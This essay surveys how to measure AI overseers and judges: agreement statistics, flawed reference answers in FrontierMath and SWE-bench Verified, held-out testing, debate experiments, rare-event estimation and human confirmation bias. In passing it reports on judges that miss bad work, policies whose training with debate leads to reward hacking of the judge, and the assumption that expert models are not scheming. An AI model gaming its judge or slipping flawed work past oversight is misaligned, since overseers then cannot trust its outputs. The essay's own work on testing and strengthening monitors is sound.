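Kappa depends on how common bad work is. If only 2% of the programs were broken and the judge made both kinds of mistake at the same rates as before, its kappa would fall to about 0.47. A rule such as "kappa must be above 0.8" could therefore reject a judge just because the policy had improved. Kappa also doesn't penalize mistakes that the overseer shares with the experts, so an overseer that made exactly the same mistakes would score a perfect 1.

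### The ceiling set by disagreement among experts

Disagreement among experts limits how much an overseer can agree with any one of them. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33.

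Suppose that each committee has the same probability *p* of making the right decision on every paper, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and setting this to 0.75 gives a *p* of about 0.85. A perfect reviewer would therefore agree with each committee on only about 85% of papers. An AI reviewer that agreed with one committee on 95% of papers would have to be reproducing some of that committee's mistakes. If the committees share prejudices, *p* is lower than 0.85.

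An acceptance criterion of 95% agreement makes little sense for work like this. It would be better to have several experts judge each item separately, and to report their agreement with each other next to the overseer's agreement with them. If the experts cannot settle an item after discussing it, the staff should probably leave it out of the accuracy figure and count it separately, because it may have no right answer.

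### When the reference answers are wrong

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how many faults can survive expert review. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed again, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later gave the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the question as well as faults in the answer key or the answer-checking script.

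In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The new version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. This count may include milder faults than the earlier counts, but the second reviewers still probably missed a lot. A second review does little to catch errors if the second expert reads the problem the same way as the first or lacks the time to solve it.

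Using AI to find errors in an answer key is useful but risks circularity. If the model that helps correct the key resembles the judge under test, errors that both miss will stay in the key, and the judge will get credit for agreeing with them. Epoch had people review the AI's flags, which protects against false alarms but not against errors the AI never flagged.

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests as its ground truth. A model has to fix a fault in real software, and the fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers screen 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one independently, and kept 500. In 2026 it audited 138 of the 500, the ones its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate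 SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code, so many working solutions failed.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for its model. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the 500, plus any among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. This is also an example of rechecking only the disagreements, since the audit would have missed any problem where o3 passed an overly lenient test every time with a bad fix.

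Errors in the reference labels limit how small an error rate anyone can establish. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that never errs will appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and a worse judge that makes the same errors as the labels could appear perfect. A laboratory that wants to show a false acceptance rate below 1% therefore has to recheck its labels until it can say their error rate is well below 1%.

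### Work that no single expert can judge

For some questions, no one person knows enough to give the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the fact that specialists can often rule an answer out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be confident that it isn't heart disease.

Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with *K* options, each belonging to a different specialist. Researchers pick one specialist at random for each question and ask whether the answer is in that person's field. A "yes" gives the right answer. A "no" rules out one wrong option, and each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the model's answer is wrong, the specialist will therefore have ruled it out one time in *K* − 1. Let *q* be the share of the model's answers that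 escaped, among the questions where the specialist said no. The model's accuracy is then

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If each question has four options and specialists rule out 10% of the model's answers, about 30% of its answers are wrong. The staff could test an overseer by applying the same formula only to the answers it approved. If specialists ruled out 2% of those, about 6% would be wrong.

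Researchers need more weak labels than ordinary ones to reach the same precision. Matching *n* ordinary labels takes (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) × *n* weak ones, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. To match 100 ordinary labels, they need 386 weak ones with four options and 70% accuracy, but about 7,100 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. The experiments by Yin and colleagues fit this. On medical abstracts, the weak labels gave an accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, they gave 10.8% instead of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

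No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the "yes" and "no" answers from the known correct answers, so the results confirm the statistics but don't show how reliably real specialists can rule out answers. With four options, a specialist who wrongly rules out a correct answer adds three times as much to the estimated error rate as that mistake should. The method also assumes that every question has an answer in exactly one field. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for debugging, by asking the engineers responsible for each component whether it caused a fault. But when two payment systems have conflicting records of a transfer, both teams might correctly say that their system works as designed.

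### Open-ended research

A research paper has no list of options to rule out, so Kirgis and colleagues tried having papers graded by the people who know most about the question, the researchers who have just answered it. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

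Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The authors had spent months on the same questions, while a conference reviewer with a few hours might have missed this problem. The agents couldn't have looked up the answers, because nobody had published them.

These graders are very well informed but not impartial. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and published the reviews so that other experts can disagree with them. Two papers are also far too few to estimate an error rate. The method probably best suits a small number of expensive checks on very important work.

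The study also includes a small test of AI overseers. While writing, the agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and over fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same flaws that the human authors did, though it mixed the most serious ones in with minor complaints. Its final verdicts matched the experts' on both papers, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed just as often. To test whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones, the researchers would need to include some that the original authors thought were good.

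## Performance on held-out tasks

A good test score is weak evidence if the overseer already had access to the answers, even when the ground truth is perfect. A task is held out if it did not influence the policy, the overseer, or the people who tuned the oversight method. Each kind of influence can invalidate a test in a different way.

### Who must not have seen the tasks

If the laboratory took its 1,000 programming problems from a public contest site and the policy was trained on the published solutions, the policy might recall those solutions instead of working them out. The staff would then be testing the judge on an unrepresentative sample of the policy's mistakes, even if the judge had never seen the problems.

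If the judge has read the solutions, it can compare a program with one it remembers instead of working out whether it is correct, and it will probably do worse on an unpublished problem. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, checked for this in a reading comprehension experiment by giving judge models a question about a story and two possible answers, but not the story. The judges were right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so they had probably not memorised the answers. This check doesn't work for programs, because a good judge can work out the answer from the program itself. The laboratory would do better to write new problems after both models have finished training.

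Staff can bias a test without training any model on it, by using it to choose a prompt. Suppose they try 20 prompts for the judge on the same 200 programs, and each prompt's true accuracy is 90%. If the prompts lead to independent mistakes, the best will score about 94% by luck, and staff who pick it and report that score will overstate its accuracy by about four points. Choosing the prompt on one set of programs and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this bias.

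Khan and colleagues kept separate sets of questions for development and testing. They used one model's preferences to select persuasive arguments, then checked that the results held for judges whose preferences had not been used. They chose their human judges without using the correct answers, based on how well people agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

### Three claims between a test score and its use

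A properly held-out test can still measure the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three claims that developers rely on when they train an AI on an easy task and hope it will do well on a harder one. Developers rely on the same claims when they infer from a judge's test score how well it will perform in use.

Suppose the laboratory tests its judge on predicting whether a program will pass a set of automatic tests. This is the proxy task. The real task is to decide whether the program does what its users need. The three claims are then:

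1. Success on the proxy task indicates success on the real task.
2. It still does when the policy's work changes.
3. The judge performs as well on the proxy task after the change as before.

Only the first claim fails if the automatic tests never check whether a user has permission to see a file. The judge still predicts the test results very well and the work never changes, but many of the programs the judge approves leak files.

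A judge can keep predicting test results accurately after passing the tests has stopped showing that the software works. For example, suppose that passing the tests does show that a short programming exercise works, but the policy then moves on to payment software. If the tests run each system separately, they miss cases where two systems have conflicting records of a transfer.

In the third case, the policy starts to write much longer programs. The laboratory has extended its tests, so passing them still shows that a program works. But the judge can no longer follow the programs well enough to predict whether they will pass.

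Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about the first claim. In their example, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. If those evaluations measure honesty badly, an AI could become excellent at predicting their results without learning how to design a better evaluation. And if nobody can evaluate the real task, nobody can directly measure how well skill at the proxy carries over to it.

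They treat the second and third claims together and find them less worrying, because developers can keep training on data from actual use. But there is a good reason to separate the two claims. If the new data consists of test results, further training can teach the judge to predict those results for longer programs, but it cannot reveal that the tests miss conflicts between payment systems, so somebody has to check the real task again after the work changes.

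### Why accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything

The staff also have to decide how to turn verdicts into a score. The table compares three judges on the laboratory's 1,000 programs, of which 200 are broken.

| | The laboratory's judge | A judge that approves everything | An overcautious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances (CA) | 770 | 800 | 620 |
| False acceptances (FA) | 20 | 200 | 20 |
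| False rejections (FR) | 30 | 0 | 180 |
| Correct rejections (CR) | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0 | 0.56 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right:

accuracy = (CA + CR) / (CA + FA + FR + CR)

The second and third judges have the same accuracy, although one catches no broken programs and the other catches 90% of them. Approving everything scores well because most of the programs work. If only 2% were broken, approving everything would be 98% accurate, while the laboratory's judge, with its error rates unchanged, would be 96% accurate.

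Macro-F1 gives good and bad work equal weight. It is the average of two scores, one for each kind:

F1 for good work = 2CA / (2CA + FA + FR)

F1 for bad work = 2CR / (2CR + FA + FR)

The laboratory's judge gets 0.97 for good work and 0.88 for bad work. The judge that approves everything gets 0.89 for good work but 0 for bad work, so its average is only 0.44.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (always right):

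MCC = (CA × CR − FA × FR) / √((CA + FA)(CA + FR)(CR + FA)(CR + FR))

When a judge approves everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

MCC has an advantage over macro-F1 because a judge can't improve it by refusing programs at random. A judge that approves a random 80% of the programs gets a macro-F1 of about 0.50, compared with 0.44 for one that approves everything, but both have an MCC of about 0. If a new oversight method makes a judge refuse more often, it is therefore worth checking that MCC has improved too.

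Like kappa, macro-F1 and MCC fall when bad work becomes rare. If 2% of programs were broken, the laboratory's judge would get a macro-F1 of 0.73 and an MCC of 0.53. The staff should use these scores only to compare methods on the same programs, and report the false acceptance and false rejection rates alongside them.

### Judges that could not see the evidence

Experiments on debate show how much a held-out score depends on the set-up. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, two models that had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

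Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the source article. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently help.

The likely explanation is that debate gave facts to judges who couldn't read the texts themselves. A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story the judge hasn't read. The laboratory's judge can already read the whole program, so a critic can only help it notice or understand something. The 2024 results on hidden texts are therefore weak evidence about how debate would work for code review.

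### Debate on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from examples and produce a grid of coloured cells. The critic ran on the same model as the policy. In the consultancy version, the policy defended the same answer without a critic.

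| Task | Policy and judge | Problems each solved alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Wrong answers approved after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 33% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 22% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 47% |
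| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 42% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the shares of verdicts that Elasky and colleagues published. Even in the pairing with the largest gain, the judge approved nearly half of the wrong answers.

The first pairing also shows why they did not rely on accuracy. Under consultancy, the judge was right about 80% of the time but approved about 61% of the wrong answers. Approving every answer would have been right about 74% of the time. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to about 88% and its MCC from roughly 0.44 to 0.67, so the judge did not improve just by refusing more often.

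In the three successful pairings, most of the benefit was fewer false acceptances, and nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. Adding a second consultant also did not help in the two code pairings where Elasky and colleagues tried it.

The size of the gain depended on the judge's prompt, which originally included instructions to distrust the policy's defence and check the program independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions in the first pairing, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Debate worked about as well as before, but consultancy improved a lot, so the instructions had inflated debate's advantage by making consultancy worse. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure, which is why the gains across the three pairings range from about 7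 to 16 points.

The 7.3 is not strictly a held-out result, because the researchers wrote the simpler prompt after studying the judge's mistakes on some of the same problems. This probably matters little, since the change did not favour debate. With the gpt-oss judge, the simpler prompt lowered scores in every format, partly because the judge produced more verdicts that the software could not read. A laboratory that changes its judge should therefore also retest the prompt.

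### A check before deployment

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than treat them as one more opinion.

The gpt-oss pairing met neither condition. In one case, the policy's program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic pointed out this failure, but the judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and approved the program with 99% confidence. An AI reviewer examined some of this judge's correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Nobody has compared the reviewer's labels with a person's, but a difference this large is unlikely to be only labelling error.

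They suggest checking both conditions before relying on debate. The laboratory would take a small sample of the work it wants to oversee, choosing tasks with known answers, and compare the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone. Staff would then read some of the judge's explanations to see whether it had tested the critic's claims. If the critic is no better than the judge, or the judge doesn't check the critic's claims, there is little point in running a debate.

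This is a sensible precaution, but five pairings are very few. Both conditions held in the three successes and failed in the two failures, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successes were also the most capable pairings. Elasky and colleagues fitted the rule to the same five results it explains, so it has not had a held-out test. A measure unrelated to the outcome would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successes above the two failures. Elasky and colleagues considered at least three measures, including the judge's general ability. With three independent measures, the chance that at least one would fit by luck is about 27%.

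The best additional evidence is an experiment in which Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the critic. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the new judge was much better on its own, which is what the first condition predicts. They call the rule a hypothesis, and the next step would be to predict the results for new pairings before running the debates.

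### Letting the experts resolve their disagreement

Debate may also be the wrong format for a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two expert models to identify the point that caused their disagreement. Over up to five turns, each expert could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then read the discussion and answered the question. In the paper's version of debate, neither expert could change its answer, whereas the critic used by Elasky and colleagues could agree with the policy from the start.

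The test had 620 cases from three collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 49.2% with debate, and 57.0% when they only read independent arguments from both experts. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and questions, and in 8 of them the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

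But the judge contributed very little. The experts nearly always reached agreement, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Elasky and colleagues warn about this deference. It worked reasonably well here because the experts often agreed on the right answer, but the judge gave almost no protection when they agreed on a wrong one. Always accepting the answer of the better expert in each pair would have averaged 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution.

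The choice of questions also limits what we can conclude from the 62.1%. Jiang and colleagues kept only cases in which exactly one expert was initially right. This allows a clean comparison of formats but excludes every case in which both experts began with the same wrong answer, and those may be the hardest for an overseer to catch. A laboratory could not select cases this way in practice because it would need to know the answers already. The method also assumes that the experts broadly follow their instructions and reason honestly, which is more plausible if the model is not scheming.

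### The same debates with different judges

The judge can change the result even when the debaters stay the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, starting below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Good results with human judges are therefore not a reason to expect the same from an AI judge.

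Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over by asking people about a different claim on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit. But they report a p-value of 1.0, so the result is no evidence of a real effect. An effect could still exist, but a larger experiment would be needed to show it.

None of these experiments trained the policy on the judge's verdicts. A good held-out score can show how well a particular judge, with a particular prompt and format, labels the kind of outputs it was tested on before such training, but not how well it will do afterwards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and protocols, training with debate will by default lead to hacking of the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

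## Average accuracy and errors on rare or hard cases

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad. An overseer that approves everything is right 99% of the time and misses all 100. A stricter overseer misses only 10 of them but also refuses 290 good outputs, so it makes 300 mistakes and is 97% accurate. If a bad output could delete a customer's data, the stricter overseer is better, since 290 unnecessary refusals do much less harm than 90 extra deletions.

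### How many bad outputs get through

The expected number of undetected bad outputs is

expected misses = *N* × *b* × *m*

where *N* is the number of outputs, *b* is the share that are bad, and *m* is the miss rate, another name for the false acceptance rate. For the stricter overseer, this is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. The table shows what happens if its error rates stay the same but the share of bad outputs changes.

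| Share of outputs that are bad | Accuracy | Bad outputs missed | Good outputs refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.1% | 1 | 293 | 3% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 10 | 290 | 24% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 100 | 264 | 77% |

The number of misses grows a hundredfold while accuracy hardly changes. When bad outputs are very rare, nearly every refusal is a false alarm.

To use the formula, the staff need to know *b*, and they can't simply count refusals. The stricter overseer refuses 3.8% of outputs when only 1% are bad, and an overseer that approves everything would suggest that none are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both of the overseer's error rates on a sample with human labels and then correcting for them. If *R* is the share of outputs refused and *r* is the share of good outputs refused, then

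*b* = (*R* − *r*) / (1 − *m* − *r*)

This gives the right answer of 1% here, but when bad outputs are rare, a small error in *r* can cause a large relative error in the estimate. If the staff measured *r* as 3.2% instead of the true 2.9%, they would estimate *b* at 0.7%.

AI judges can miss most of the errors they are asked to catch. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything (92.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected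 16% of the valid feedback. The judges were tested on a single task, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

### Severity and shared causes

The formula counts every miss equally. Suppose 5 of the 100 bad outputs would delete data and the other 95 have cosmetic faults. One overseer misses 10 cosmetic faults and no deletions, while another misses one cosmetic fault and one deletion. The second has fewer misses, but most customers would prefer the first.

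Staff can handle this by giving each kind of fault a severity weight *s* and adding up the results:

expected harm = *N* × (*b*₁*m*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*m*₂*s*₂ + …)

Suppose a missed cosmetic fault counts as 1 and a missed deletion as *w*. An overseer that misses ten cosmetic faults scores 10, and one that misses a cosmetic fault and a deletion scores 1 + *w*, so the second is worse whenever *w* is above 9. Weights also save expert time, because the staff can check the serious kinds of fault most thoroughly. But to use weights, the staff have to assume that all harms can be measured on one scale and added up. When the ranking of two overseers depends on the exact weights, the staff should report it for a range of weights.

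The formula also gives only an average, and errors with a common cause tend to occur together. An overseer that misses 10 bad outputs every day has the same average as one that misses none for nine days and 100 on the tenth. The second pattern could occur if the overseer misreads a software library that every team has just adopted. A repair team may be able to handle 10 faults a day but not 100 at once.

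The results of Jain and colleagues suggest that different judges share mistakes too. If each of the 14 judges wrongly refused 4% of the valid feedback, independently of the others, four or more would refuse the same valid item only about 0.2% of the time. In the experiment, this happened 4.5% of the time, though a few of these cases may be errors in the human labels. A majority vote also missed most of the invalid feedback, catching only 19.2% of it. Refusing anything that at least four judges objected to raised this to 30.9%.

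### What a clean record shows

Suppose an overseer makes no mistakes in *n* trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

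*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for use with more than 30 patients, when surgeons had not yet seen a disaster in a procedure.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. It may be much lower, but the trials can't show that.

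An overseer's miss rate is the share of bad outputs it fails to catch, so only bad outputs count as trials. If the staff check 3,000 ordinary outputs and 1% are bad, the overseer has faced only about 30 trials. If the overseer catches them all, the staff can conclude that at most about 0.1% of all outputs are undetected bad ones, but the miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The 0.1% limit no longer holds if the policy later produces ten times as many bad outputs. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the staff need about 300 bad outputs with no misses, which means checking about 30,000 ordinary outputs when 1% are bad.

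The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 30 small variations on each of 100 tasks, and the overseer gets all the variations of a task right or all of them wrong, there are only 100 independent trials and the upper limit is 3%.

A test can also allow one failure. The chance of seeing no failures or one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

For large *n*, this is close to e^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*), which equals 5% when *np* is about 4.74. The upper limit is therefore about 4.74/*n*, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000.

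The extra trials make a good overseer less likely to fail by bad luck. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, the overseer passes the test that allows no failures 74% of the time and the test that allows one failure 92% of the time. The staff have to choose between the two tests before they start. If they run 3,000 trials and add 1,740 more only when they see exactly one failure, an overseer with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

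### Oversampling dangerous situations

Random samples contain few dangerous cases, so it is often cheaper to look for them deliberately. Say 2% of the laboratory's programs change who can access a file, and the staff expect the worst bugs there. A random sample of 3,000 programs would include only about 60 of these. The staff could instead check 1,500 of them and 1,500 others. If the judge approved bad programs in 2% of the access cases and 0.2% of the others, the overall rate would be

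0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.24%

Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 1.1%, nearly five times too high. The weights are right only if the staff know how common access changes are in real use. Oversampling also helps only if they have guessed correctly which cases are dangerous.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to a model's outputs. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. An answer that the altered model produces 50 times as often as the original counts as one fiftieth of an answer. Over *k* samples, the estimated probability of harm is

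(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 if not, *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of producing it, and *Q*(*x*) is the altered model's. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could, so Angell and colleagues can mix the two models together.

The researchers tested this on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 10,000 random samples per request it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The new method produced similar probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, the researchers checked it against batches of 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests whose batches contained no harmful answer, so the comparison is weak evidence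 about much rarer failures.

A small change in wording can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of answering one request harmfully, but a 1.5 in a thousand chance for a paraphrase with nearly the same meaning. Testing many versions of a dangerous task can therefore be more useful than testing one version very thoroughly.

The biggest limitation for testing an overseer is that an AI judge decided which answers were harmful. The method can't count harm that this judge doesn't recognise, and the laboratory most wants to find those cases. The staff could still use an altered policy to produce bad programs with little effort, but they would need access to the policy's internal workings and independent ground truth to label the programs.

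Some newer methods avoid altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in the rare failure. This depends on the model's internal signals giving some early warning. Parulekar and Liu (2026) caution in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing estimates are still unreliable for the rarest events, where they can drop to zero or be consistently too high or too low.

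### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Another approach is to measure failures that are common enough to observe and extend the trend. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure how likely each request is to produce a bad answer. Even if none of 1,000 requests has produced one, some are more likely to than others.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these probabilities often rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. If we write it as 10 to the power −*e*, then *e* shrinks by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (*e* = 4), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (*e* = 3). If *e* keeps shrinking by a quarter, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.69 for 100,000, so the riskiest of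 100,000 requests will typically have a probability of about 2%. They fit this trend to the ten riskiest requests in their sample.

The main test used AI-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 900 requests predicted the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous error. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence to save computation, but a smaller experiment that accepted differently worded answers also gave good forecasts.

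The method depends on future requests resembling the tested ones and on a sample large enough to show how the tail behaves. It would not work for a failure triggered only by requests unlike any that were tested. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would be too expensive.

A laboratory could adapt this method to its judge by estimating, for each task, how often the policy writes a bad program that the judge approves. Extrapolating from these estimates would be useful as an early warning. Extrapolation alone seems a poor basis for approving a judge, since nobody can check the forecast in the range where it matters most.

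### Separate scores for hard groups

The laboratory's judge missed 20 of 200 broken programs, or 10%. Suppose 20 of the 200 had permission bugs, and the judge missed 16 of those but only 4 of the other 180. Its miss rate would be 80% on permission bugs and about 2% on everything else. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that such unevenness can bias an evaluation. Its method of correcting for a judge's mistakes can treat different kinds of output separately.

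Staff should choose the groups before they see the results. If they look at 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of looking unusually bad by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Choosing afterwards also makes it easy to hide a group with poor results by merging it into a larger one. But choosing in advance helps only if staff think of the right groups, and each group needs enough cases.

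Combining upper limits for separate groups can give a much too pessimistic limit on the overall error rate. Suppose there are ten equally common groups and the judge makes no mistakes in 300 trials on each. The limit for each group is 1%, so the average of the ten limits is also 1%. But the 3,000 trials taken together give an overall limit of 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way.

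Missing verdicts can also hide poor performance on a hard group of cases. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests AI judges on human rights violations. One judge, Fanar, had a safety filter that disproportionately blocked it from assessing responses containing violations. On the cases it did assess, it still missed up to 20 violations for every compliant response it wrongly flagged. Staff should therefore report how many cases in each group received no verdict.

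### When the overseer starts with the wrong belief

One important group is cases where the model is wrong but the overseer already expects it to be right. An overseer who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, but will miss all of the model's mistakes.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in this situation. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

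In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, chatted with the model and then revised their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far (on a log-odds scale) as when it was right. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group did better than the other half when the model was wrong, but its overall accuracy was not measurably different. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

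In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated how likely each answer was, read the model's answer and reasoning, gave new probabilities, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online before giving a final verdict. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. The lists did not help, as freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not.

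More worryingly, participants on average became more confident in the model's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the experiment that paid $15 for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any one of the model's claims took it as support for the model's conclusion.

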